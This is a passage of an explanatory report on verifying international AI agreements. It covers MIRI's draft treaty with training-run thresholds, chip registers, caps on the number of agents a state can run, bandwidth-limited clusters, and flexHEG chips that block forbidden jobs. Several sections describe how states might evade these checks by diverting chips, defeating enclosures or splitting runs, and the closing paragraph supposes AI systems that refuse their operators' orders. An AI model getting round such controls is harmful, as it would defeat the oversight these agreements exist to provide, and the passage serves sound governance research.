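Evaluations provide even less information about future models. A protected area of a chip could run the test and confirm that the tested model has the same weights (the numbers set by training) as the one in use. That would stop a state from submitting a weaker model, but it would reveal nothing about a model the state hasn't trained yet. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, says that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

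### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues combine most of these instruments in a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and the draft is meant to prevent superintelligence until it can be developed safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, open to other countries, through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work.

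The draft regulates training runs by size. Anyone could carry out a run below 10²² operations without approval. At the speeds the draft assumes, 16 H100s could finish a run of about that size in a week. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval in advance. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Companies had already completed training runs above the ban's threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Many of these models are free to download, so governments could not recall them. The draft instead bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. It also restricts research into better training methods, because they would let a violator achieve more with the same chips.

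To get a medium-sized training run approved, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run started, and the technical body could order a pause later if the model showed worrying abilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, was more lenient. It would have counted 30 days without a response from the international agency as approval.

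The chip rules apply to any group of chips that share a building or a fast connection and together are more powerful than 16 H100s. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 servers is over the limit by itself. Within 120 days, governments would have to bring all such groups into declared sites and hand over a register of the chips' type, number and location. They would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had seen them destroyed. Owners could keep their property and use it remotely.

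Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips as a compromise. Few private individuals own that many, since they cost about $500,000 in 2025, and an undeclared cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A lower limit would give inspectors far more places to search, while a higher one would let a hidden cluster reach that total sooner.

The technical body could check the declared sites with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements, and by repeating some of the declared work. If it could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks. To limit future breakouts, the Council could cap the number of new chips made each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth.

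A party that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, and the United States and China are its only initial members, so either could veto an inspection of itself. In the earlier draft, a council of 15 could order inspections by majority vote. The later draft relies more on American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which would receive everything the technical body learned. A veto would look suspicious, but a rival can badly misread a refusal, as Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s shows.

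The procedure for settling doubts is also slow compared with a training run. A party that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. A state with 10,000 chips could finish its training run in that time. In urgent cases the draft therefore allows any party with credible evidence to act without waiting for the Council. The permitted measures include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

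### Finding the chips in time

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all of this at once, so they sketch a path in six stages, starting with joint declarations and research on verification. In the second stage, the United States and China would set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems, and notify each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test the checks before the treaty took effect. The last two stages are preparing for superintelligence and eventually building it. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

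Once the treaty was in force, authorities would look for the largest clusters first, because these are the easiest to find and could break the threshold soonest. For a cluster that starts a forbidden run on the first day, the table compares the draft's deadlines with its own estimates of training time.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration | Time left to respond |
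|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | None |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 2 days |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 17 days |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Almost none |

The deadlines are so close to the training times that authorities would often discover a cluster just before it finished training. At the slower speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would have 19 days left to deal with a cluster of 1,000 chips and about six months for one of 100. At either speed, the largest sites would need inspectors inside before the treaty took effect, and Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking chips before then.

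The schedule also allows two years for the smallest groups, while the treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every group above the limit. Authorities would have to trace these small groups through sales records and interviews with technicians. They could also offer to buy chips, including broken ones that somebody might repair. Officers could pose as dealers to catch people trading chips illegally.

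### Why the draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan leaves a short breakout time, because a country that decided to ignore the treaty would still have its data centres and might move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give other countries a decade or more of warning. Scher and colleagues still prefer monitoring, mainly because people could keep using existing AI services. They think inspectors can track chips and check their use well enough that the longer warning is not clearly worth losing those services.

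They also expect monitoring to attract members. A country inside the treaty could keep its chips and buy more, but members would not sell chips to countries outside it. Many governments would probably refuse to join if that meant destroying a valuable industry, and there would be no treaty if the United States or China refused.

This makes the draft much better at stopping some violations than others. A state that hid 16 chips would need two years to train a forbidden model, which leaves time for a mistake or a whistleblower to expose it. A state that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could cross the threshold in an afternoon. The buffer below the dangerous level would help, but preventing this would depend mostly on the other parties' ability to disable the site quickly and on the state's belief that they would. Scher and colleagues are optimistic about this if governments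 have the political will. The slow responses to Iranian and Russian violations give less reason for optimism, although a government that feared extinction might act faster.

The rules on withdrawal are meant to close part of this gap. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, so that it left without the means to build a dangerous model. But a country planning a breakout would have good reason not to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including keeping important hardware in third countries that could seize it, similar to the deposit that Patell and Guest discuss.

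Scher and colleagues' preference for monitoring also depends on what the remaining chips would run. In August 2025, they thought existing models were probably not capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on ruling out new training. They warned that this would get harder the longer governments waited. Models have improved a lot since then, and inspectors today would also have to find out what the permitted models were being used for.

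## Limits on the capacity to deploy AI

A treaty that stopped new training would still leave each state with its existing models and the chips to run them. Many of these models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A state could promise its rivals not to run a million agents for cyberattacks, but this is a conduct pledge. If the state already has a million agents writing software for banks, it could break the pledge within hours by giving them new instructions.

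A state without the chips to run a million agents would have to buy or make more, and find buildings and electricity for them, before it could launch such an attack. Its rivals might notice these preparations. A cap that keeps a state in this position is a capability limit.

Harack and colleagues consider deployment generally harder to regulate than development. A request to search a program for security flaws may be legitimate from the company that wrote it and criminal from somebody else, so an inspector would have to know the context. The inspector would also have to read private or secret requests, and most methods of checking them are far slower than inference itself. A cap on hardware avoids these problems because the inspector only counts machines. They briefly mention this idea as a subject for future work, suggesting limits on large data centres, inference chips, certain robots or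 electric power.

A cap on deployment capacity is useful mainly against harms that grow with the number of agents. It would do little about the risk that even a few answers from a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

### From chips to agents

The number of agents a state can run at once depends on three quantities:

agents at once = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

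*First results from AA-AgentPerf* describes one way to measure the capacity to deploy AI. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI systems, replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a machine and adds agents until they run slower than a set speed. According to Nvidia, one of its GB300 chips can run 57.5 agents at 30 tokens a second each, using the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. If all the agents were generating text at once, the chip would produce 1,725 tokens a second. The older H200 ran 1.4 agents.

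A state with 10,000 GB300s could therefore run at most 10,000 × 1,725 ÷ 30 = 575,000 agents. The table shows how this maximum changes under other assumptions. The second row assumes a hypothetical model that needs half as much computing per token, and the third assumes that the chip's total output stays the same when each agent runs more slowly.

| 10,000 chips of this type | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per agent | Agents at once |
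|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,725 | 30 | 575,000 |
| GB300, model twice as efficient | 3,450 | 30 | 1,150,000 |
| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro, slower agents | 1,725 | 15 | 1,150,000 |
| H200, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42 | 30 | 14,000 |

With the more efficient model, the state can run more than a million agents without adding chips. It only has to load a different file, a change that satellites can't detect. Better software for running the same model has a similar effect, and Artificial Analysis found that such software for DeepSeek V4 Pro improved almost daily after the model's release.

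Real models differ by much more than a factor of two in how many agents the same chips can run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their figures for working hours imply only about 33 to 167 million agents on the most capable models. Switching from those models to DeepSeek V4 Pro would therefore multiply the number of agents by between 11 and 57. By the same ratio, a GB300 that can run 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro could run only one to five on the most capable models.

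The cheaper agents are less capable, so the number of agents is a poor measure of the threat. But cheap agents may not stay weak for long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best downloadable model is only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

A ceiling of one million agents would also be extremely strict for a great power. China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If it received the same share of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate, it could run about 190 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. To get below one million, it would have to give up more than 99 percent of those chips. Caps between great powers would probably have to be much higher, and would limit the size of an attack but still allow a large one.

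A cap also does not limit the total work agents do. A state with room for 100,000 agents can get as many hours of work in ten days as a million agents would do in one. The cap would give defenders nine more days, which could matter if they were racing to repair the same flaws.

### What to count

Negotiators would also have to choose a unit for the cap. Counting chips would be simplest, but a state that replaced 10,000 H200s with the same number of GB300s could run about 41 times as many agents. Counting operations per second would be better, though inference also depends on how much memory a chip has and how fast data can move in and out of it.

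In November 2026, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of all AI chips sold to date to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while their computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown only 2.6-fold. A Russian news report on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the year to the second quarter of 2026 and Epoch's 90 percent range as 4.2 to 5.1. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supplied half of the computing power but about 73 percent of the capacity to run agents.

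Suppose a treaty had frozen each state's 8-bit operations per second in mid-2025 but let states replace old chips with new ones. If a state's mix of chips had then changed as the world's did, the state could have run about 77 percent more agents a year later (4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.77) without breaking the treaty.

Epoch's index might make a better unit. As Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), it accounts for memory and communication between chips. It rates one GB300 equal to eight H200s, whereas the benchmark implies a ratio of 41. The two assume different workloads, and the benchmark may have put the H200 at a disadvantage, because Artificial Analysis set up that chip itself while Nvidia tuned the GB300. Under a cap equal to 8,000 H200s, a state could own 1,000 GB300s using the index but only about 195 using the benchmark. When Epoch checked its index against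 a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

Electric power is easier to estimate from outside, but the number of agents it can run depends on the chips. By Nvidia's figures, one megawatt supports 61,400 agents on GB300s and 2,600 on H200s, so a state could stay within a power cap and run about 24 times as many agents by replacing H200s with GB300s.

Whatever unit the cap uses, the parties would have to revise it regularly or forbid upgrades to newer chips. Epoch expects growth to slow, partly because it rates Nvidia's next platform at only about 2.2 times the GB300. Forbidding upgrades would prevent growth from newer chips but not the gains from better models and software.

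### Clusters that can run models but not train large ones

A state may accept that its rival will keep running AI models but want to make it hard to train new ones. Running and training can use the same chips, but they need very different connections. A group of chips that holds a whole model receives requests and sends answers, which are mostly text. Groups that train a model together must exchange gradients, which are long lists of corrections to the model's numbers.

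Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow link to everything else. Harack and colleagues call this a "fixed set" policy because each chip can communicate quickly only with a specific set of others. Citing Scher and Thiergart's calculations, they say the link might have to be as slow as one megabit a second to make forbidden training about 100 times as difficult, even with better ways to train across many sites.

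A rough calculation shows why the limit affects training much more than running a model. If a model has a trillion parameters and the gradient for each takes 16 bits, sending one full set of gradients over that link takes 16 million seconds, or about six months. If a token takes 17 bits, the same link can carry nearly 59,000 tokens a second. The limit has to be so low because developers can compress the gradients and exchange them less often.

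The limit on the link would allow enough output for 128 GB300s running the most capable models, which would write about 19,000 tokens a second in total if each chip ran five agents at 30 tokens a second each. The same chips could write about 220,000 tokens a second with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the limit would also hold back some permitted work. Loading a trillion-parameter model through the link would take months, so the owner would need another way to bring models in, such as carrying in drives while inspectors watched.

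A group can still train on its own despite the slow link. At the speeds in the earlier examples, 128 H100s would need about seven months to reach 10²⁴ operations, compared with three days for 10,000 chips working together. Fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a finished model, also remains possible because small changes need little computing power.

Harack and colleagues also warn that developers may use one model to write training data for a stronger one. At 59,000 tokens a second, a single group could send out five billion tokens of such data a day. A state could then train a model on that data elsewhere, so the rule would work only if inspectors knew about all the large clusters.

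The main attraction is that inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code. Harack and colleagues call this a blunt mechanism. It reveals little about the owner's work, but it also hampers harmless work and can only slow the training of large models. More precise rules could ban such training and leave other work alone, but the verifier would need to see more of what the owner is doing.

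### How long rewiring takes

How much warning a bandwidth limit gives depends on how long the owner would need to reconnect the groups. Harack and colleagues say reconnecting them would be easy and therefore want comprehensive monitoring, but they don't estimate how long it would take.

In the earlier example, a state has 10,000 H100s and its rival needs a week to respond. The chips are now in 79 separate groups. If technicians need two weeks to install the switches and cables to connect them, and the forbidden training run then takes three days, the run ends 17 days after the work begins. Cameras reveal the work within a day, so the rival has a margin of 17 − 1 − 7 = 9 days.

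If the state has already laid the cables and can connect them in two days, the margin falls to 5 − 1 − 7, or minus three days. Inspectors would therefore have to look for spare switches and unused cables as well as check the live connections.

Limits on chip density would spread chips out by capping how many a state could keep in one area. Like a cap on cluster size, these limits would become less effective as developers got better at training across distant sites, and each extra site would raise the cost of inspection.

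Harack and colleagues point out that commercial data centres cluster in places such as Northern Virginia, where power and internet connections are plentiful. A location check there would have to be precise to tell neighbouring sites apart. Armed forces would probably accept only rough location checks on their own chips, because precise locations could help an enemy target them. Commercial and military chips might therefore need different rules.

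### The Oxford ratings

Harack, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and his colleagues rated six kinds of agreement in 2025. They asked whether states could verify each one immediately, and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable immediately? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
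| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "no" for data centres applies to detailed rules about computations, such as which models may run and which requests they may answer. To verify these, states would need the sealed records and neutral data centre described earlier, and it is not yet clear whether anyone can make such a centre secure enough. Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years.

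A cap on chips would not have to wait for this, because methods for roughly measuring total computing power are described as available and relatively mature.

The ratings are expert judgements, though Harack and colleagues made them under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including military secrecy and rapid progress in algorithms. They rate weapons lower partly because a weapon moves and its owner can change the software after an inspection. Almost any detail of its design might also help an enemy defeat it. Methods for inspecting a weapon without revealing such details are still speculative, and a military might not accept them even after five years of engineering.

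### Opening part of a weapon

In *AI Verification*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Matthew Mittelsteadt (2021) tried to reduce the amount a military would have to reveal. A drone contains many subsystems, such as navigation, communications and firing, and inspectors who want to know whether AI can fire the weapon may not need to see all of them.

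The owner would divide the drone into closed "quarantine zones" and open "verification zones". Inspectors would assume that every closed zone contained AI. They would then examine the open firing system and trace the source of its commands. If a command could come from a closed zone, they would have to assume that AI could fire the weapon. If every command came from a human operator through open zones, the drone would pass. Mittelsteadt compares this with an iPhone, where Apple would presumably be more willing to show inspectors the flashlight code than the whole operating system.

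Inspectors could also look for AI chips and see which parts the chips control. After the visit, they could use a hash of the approved code to detect changes, or attach a sensor that measures the radiation the electronics give off as the code runs. Harack and colleagues consider the radiation method very speculative and unproven for weapons, especially against a state trying to deceive the sensor.

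This method could show whether a drone allowed the kind of human control that Trump and Xi discussed in November 2026. The result would stay true longer if no circuit connected the AI to the trigger than if only software separated them.

Harack and colleagues point out that an AI system elsewhere could send the command to fire, which would get around even a physical barrier. The drone would then depend on a radio link or a cable, so the barrier would still limit its range and independence.

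### One device, one model

Another way to prevent a quick change is to pair each device permanently with one approved model. Harack and colleagues sketch how this might work:

1. The manufacturer seals the chip in an enclosure whose exact physical structure acts as a secret key. Even slight damage to the enclosure destroys the key.
2. Both sides watch as technicians load the approved model, which the device encrypts with its key.
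3. A switch blows fuses inside the enclosure, so the device can't accept another model.
4. The device can run the model, but nobody can copy it out in readable form.

The owner of the 400 drones in the earlier example could no longer change them all with one update. If its technicians could replace the sealed chips in ten drones a day, the whole fleet would take 40 days. If a rival detected the work after five days and needed another 14 to respond, its response would take effect 21 days before the last drone was altered. The owner would already have about 190 altered drones by then, so the rival's margin would be shorter if that many were dangerous.

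Nobody is known to have built such a device, and an enclosure sensitive enough to protect the key might fail under the ordinary stresses of military use. The ban on updates is also a serious problem, because if an enemy found that a pattern painted on a roof confused the drones, the drones' owner could not correct the model without replacing the chips.

A less restrictive version would let inspectors check a hash of the model after loading and again later, perhaps even in the wreckage of a drone. The owner could still install a different model between checks, so this version would mainly provide verification after the fact. Harack and colleagues think several years of focused work might produce the hardware. Licences enforced by chips are another possibility, but are also speculative.

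### Counting the weapons instead

States could avoid having to inspect software by capping the number of weapons able to carry AI. Inspectors would count every armed drone or uncrewed ship above a certain size and assume that it could operate without human control. Owners could change the software freely, because each weapon would already count as autonomous.

Such a cap would give the most warning for large weapons. If an uncrewed warship took two years to build, a rival that needed three months to detect the work and a year to respond would be ready nine months before the ship was finished. The rival could detect the construction without seeing the ship's code, much as navies counted battleships in the 1920s. But it would not learn how well the ship fought, and better software could make a fleet of the same size much more dangerous.

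Small drones are far harder to cap. If a factory could make 1,000 a day, a state limited to 10,000 could double its fleet in ten days. It might also fit weapons to civilian drones that the cap did not cover.

Harack and colleagues discuss limiting what each device can do. A state might show that its drones have too little computing power, memory or electricity to operate with full autonomy. It would then have to refit them before it could break a ban on full autonomy, but inspectors would have to examine the hardware closely. More efficient models would weaken this limit, since a chip too weak for autonomy today might be adequate in a few years.

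## Chips built to refuse forbidden work

A state with 10,000 AI chips could finish a forbidden training run in three days, before most rivals could respond. Destroying the chips would remove the danger but also end their useful work. Some researchers therefore want to build the rule into the chips, so that they run permitted work and block the rest. To break the rule, the state would first have to defeat the mechanism in many chips or make new chips without it. Either would take time, which might give rivals some warning.

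Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. They call it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It is flexible because the parties could change the rules after the chips leave the factory.

### How the chip blocks a job

The design works like this:

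1. At the factory, workers seal the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor.
2. Sensors in the enclosure detect drilling or cutting. If someone tries to break in, a separate circuit erases the device's secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip.
3. The parties to the agreement write the rules as software and sign them with cryptographic keys. The processor installs the rules only if enough of the right parties have signed.
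4. The rules expire after a set time, such as three months, and the chip stops working unless the owner installs a new signed version. The parties can also require an operating licence, which is a signed permission to use the device for a limited time.
5. When the owner starts a job, the processor checks it against the rules. It blocks the job if it breaks them or if the licence has run out.

A chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block a command to stop. An expiring licence avoids this problem because the chip stops running unless it receives a new one. But a licence can take a long time to expire. A three-day training run could start and finish long before a three-month licence expired, so the rules themselves have to block that run.

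The processor also has to detect a large run from inside one chip, where the work looks like ordinary arithmetic. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that each processor attach a log to the data it sends, listing every device that contributed and how many operations each performed. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip kept only a single total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. For a million devices, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

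A developer might try to evade the limit by stopping a training run just below it, saving the partly trained model and loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary data. One remedy is for the processor to accept large files from outside only after a set period has passed since an auditor first recorded them. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations per run and the period is three months, training a model with 10²⁷ operations takes ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months.

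### Proving and binding

The same device can prove what a chip did or restrict what it will do. For proof, the processor signs a statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train. It can do this without disclosing the exact number, and without the neutral data centre that recomputation schemes need. This is retrospective verification, and the owner can stop providing the statements at any time. To restrict the owner in advance, the processor has to block the forbidden work.

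Binding needs a much stronger enclosure than proof does. For proof, Petrie and Aarne think it's enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can find later, because a state that wants to hide its cheating can't risk leaving them on many devices. Marks won't deter a state that has decided to break the agreement openly, so for binding the enclosure has to disable the AI chip before anyone can get around the rules. It could send a surge of voltage through the chip, permanently change thousands of tiny switches inside it, or burn it with a small reactive charge.

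Petrie and colleagues also describe a voluntary version called a binding commitment. The owner locks its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, cannot undo this early, and can prove to others that the lock is in place. Suppose states A and B lock their chips for a year at a time and agree to renew each lock six months before it ends. If B fails to renew, A finds out six months before B's chips are free, which is enough time if A needs five months to respond. Without the early renewal, A might find out only a day before B's chips were free.

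B might also want to see A renew first. To avoid this standoff, the two could take turns locking a small part of their chips at a time.

### How long the lock would hold

No enclosure will keep out a determined state forever. Petrie and Aarne thought in 2025 that states could probably defeat the best ones then available, though they could not estimate the cost per device. Only four products on sale had the highest rating under the American standard for such protection. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but someone had broken an older IBM device. These four products protect small processors for cryptography. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure also has to release that heat without giving an attacker a way in.

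Locks that a state can break may still provide some warning if it has to break each one separately. Suppose the state with 10,000 H100s has secretly learned to open the enclosures safely and can free 50 chips a day. If each chip joins the forbidden run as soon as it is freed, the run reaches 10²⁴ operations after about 34 days. A rival that notices within a day and needs a week to respond has a margin of 34 − 1 − 7, or 26 days. With ordinary chips, the run would take about 3 days, so the margin would be 3 − 1 − 7, or minus 5 days.

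A flaw in the software could erase this gain. If one line of code unlocked every chip at once, the run would again take three days. The state could also prepare the attack in a laboratory, using a few chips it had reported as broken, and rivals would see nothing until the attack began.

### What inspectors would still have to find

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, lists several ways around the mechanism. A state could tamper with chips in a known data centre, sabotage them at the factory, divert them to a secret site, or use chips that never had the mechanism. It would need many chips for a forbidden training run, but might need only one to steal a protected model.

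To catch sabotage at the factory, Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors dismantle and scan perhaps one finished device in 1,000. Like random audits of records, this would probably expose a large batch of sabotaged devices but miss an isolated one. They would also give each buyer a random assortment of devices, so a state that had sabotaged a batch couldn't arrange to buy it. In data centres, inspectors would look for damaged enclosures and ask why any chip had been switched off.

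Diverted chips are harder to deal with, because some chips do get lost. A government could report 500 as missing and install them in a secret data centre. If the chips can only prove what they have done, nothing stops the government from using them and withholding the proof. If the chips need licences to run, the other parties can refuse to renew the licences, and the government has to break into the chips to keep using them.

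The mechanism can't restrict chips that lack it, including all older ones. Aarne and Petrie want a census of these chips, backed by a registry, and would recall some to add the mechanism. They expect the parties to exempt consumer graphics chips, partly because intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone buying huge numbers of them. Any country that can make its own AI chips could start producing them without the mechanism. Its rivals would have to detect this at the factories, but they would have as long as the chips take to make.

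A developer might also split a powerful system into several models, each below the limit, and send each request to the best-suited model. The processors could not easily detect that the models were parts of one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting the limit lower to account for such splitting.

### Agreements that prove and agreements that bind

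Aarne and Petrie compare two ways to use the mechanism in an agreement that covers nearly all new data-centre chips. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only prove what they have done, and states comply because a violation would lead the others to abandon their restraint. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce common rules, which no state can change without other states' signatures.

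A ruleset-based agreement seems to offer more assurance about the future, since a government can't change its mind overnight. Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. They reach this conclusion with a simple model of two rival states. Each state values the agreement at 1, and values both losing an AI race and a catastrophe that ruins both sides at 0. If one state defects, the race resumes. A state keeps to the agreement if

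value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after defecting first < 1

The table shows the highest chance of winning at which a state would still comply.

| Value of winning | 10% chance of catastrophe | 30% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the top left cell a reasonable case. They base the 10 percent partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. They argue that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind. The value of winning would be close to 1 for states that mostly want to keep what they have, and could be from 2 to 10 for states that want as much as they can get, so 1.5 is a compromise. The result depends heavily on this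 guess. If winning is worth 3, a state would defect even if going first gave it no advantage, because it would still have an even chance of winning.

The two kinds of agreement differ in how much a state gains by defecting first. Under a verification-based agreement, the other state can stop complying as soon as it learns of the breach. If this limits the defector's chance of winning to 60 percent, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.81, so the state complies. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state that had secretly found a way to unlock its chips would race while its rival's chips were still locked. If that raised its chance of winning to 80 percent, defecting would be worth 1.08. The defector could also refuse to sign any rule change that would free its rival to race.

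This stability comes from deterrence rather than advance assurance. If a verification-based agreement collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could start a very fast race. The rival could respond, but might not be able to undo the defector's gains. Aarne and Petrie accept that binding rules would be safer if a state could win, or cause a catastrophe, within hours of a breach, but in 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible.

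They also note that the model treats conquest by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, though most governments would presumably prefer losing to other humans to seeing everyone destroyed. If losing to a rival is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the top left cell drops from 74 to 68 percent. The model assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement, but real governments would argue over a refused inspection or a suspicious building.

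If winning is worth 1.5, the inequality implies that no advantage would tempt a state once the chance of catastrophe exceeded 1 − 1/1.5, or one-third. The paper gives this limit as 1/1.5, or two-thirds, which does not follow from its formula. Aarne and Petrie call the general conclusion unrealistic because a state certain of winning could use some of its lead to make the race less dangerous.

### Back doors, vetoes and abuse

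A country has good reason to distrust a physical enclosure that its rival designed. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in an enclosure could be even harder to find. Aarne and Petrie propose that rivals design the enclosure together and justify every choice to each other. Under their proposal, the design of the guarantee processor would be public so that anyone could examine it.

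If the rivals can't work together, each side could make its own processor, and every device would contain both and lock if they disagreed. Each side could also build its own enclosure, with one fitted inside the other. Aarne and Petrie expect this duplication to be affordable if it raises the extra cost from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent. Alternatively, each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since neither wants its rival to evade the restrictions. This wouldn't work for the processors, because a country could hide a flaw in the licence system and use it to shut down its rival's chips.

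If every major state has to sign each new version of the rules, any of them can block a change. Because everyone's chips would stop working when the rules expired, a state could also refuse to sign until it got what it wanted. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group extend the existing rules. But if one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own chips. If two out of three signatures are needed, two states could threaten the third. Keeping each state's signing key in a sealed device that numbers everything it signs might prevent the state from approving two versions for the same period, but nobody has worked out the details.

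Those who control the rules could also abuse them, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only one country uses. Requiring several states' consent makes this less likely, and Baker and colleagues want the same safeguard for any enforcement through verification hardware. Petrie and colleagues point out that governments gain no new power to stop anyone's work if chips only prove what they have done.

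A further protection is a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of permitted uses that remains when a licence or the full rules expire. It could allow any work on a small cluster with slow outside connections, and only approved models to be run on larger ones. A government that withheld a licence could then stop a company from training a new model, but not from running an approved one. But the parties could not reliably correct the baseline later, so if an approved model turned out to be dangerous, chips around the world might still be allowed to run it.

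The researcher David Dalrymple's original idea went further, with devices that would have enforced the rules without reporting to anyone and first rules that would have limited what later ones could require. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, conclude that early versions probably could not do this. Programmers would have to define exactly what counts as a back door or a demand for information, and the part of the software that enforced those definitions would have to be right the first time.

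### Years of preparation

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They roughly estimated that adding the mechanism to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too outdated for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work.

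If manufacturers waited for an agreement like Plan A and started at the beginning of 2029, the new chips would take over between late 2032 and late 2036. In the slow case, the halt planned for 2035 would begin almost two years before the hardware was ready to enforce it.

The estimate also assumes that companies keep buying chips at the recent pace, because new chips make old ones obsolete. An agreement that capped chip production would slow this turnover and keep chips without the mechanism useful for longer. The parties would then have to destroy those chips, add the mechanism to them or watch them closely.

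Adding a device to existing servers would be faster. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because companies other than the chipmaker could produce it. An attacker might separate such a device from the AI chip more easily, so it would still need a good enclosure. Security software for existing chips could be ready even sooner, but it can only prove what an owner ran, because the owner can load different software at any time.

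Governments would therefore have to pay for this work before knowing whether they would need it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any American government project to build human-level AI include a team working on verification technology, including controls built into chips. Petrie and colleagues hope that commercial demand will fund some of it, since AI companies already want better protection against theft of their models. Until the hardware is ready, an agreement would have to rely on inspectors, seals and cameras.

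### Giving up the ability to strike

Chip rules could also support the foreclosure guarantees that Patell and Guest discuss, which would make a state unable to do what its rivals fear. The United States could build AI systems without the capabilities it would need to destroy another country, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. It could also build systems that have these capabilities but refuse to use them, even when their operator orders it. If a rival were sure that the United States had done either, it would not have to trust any future president to hold back.

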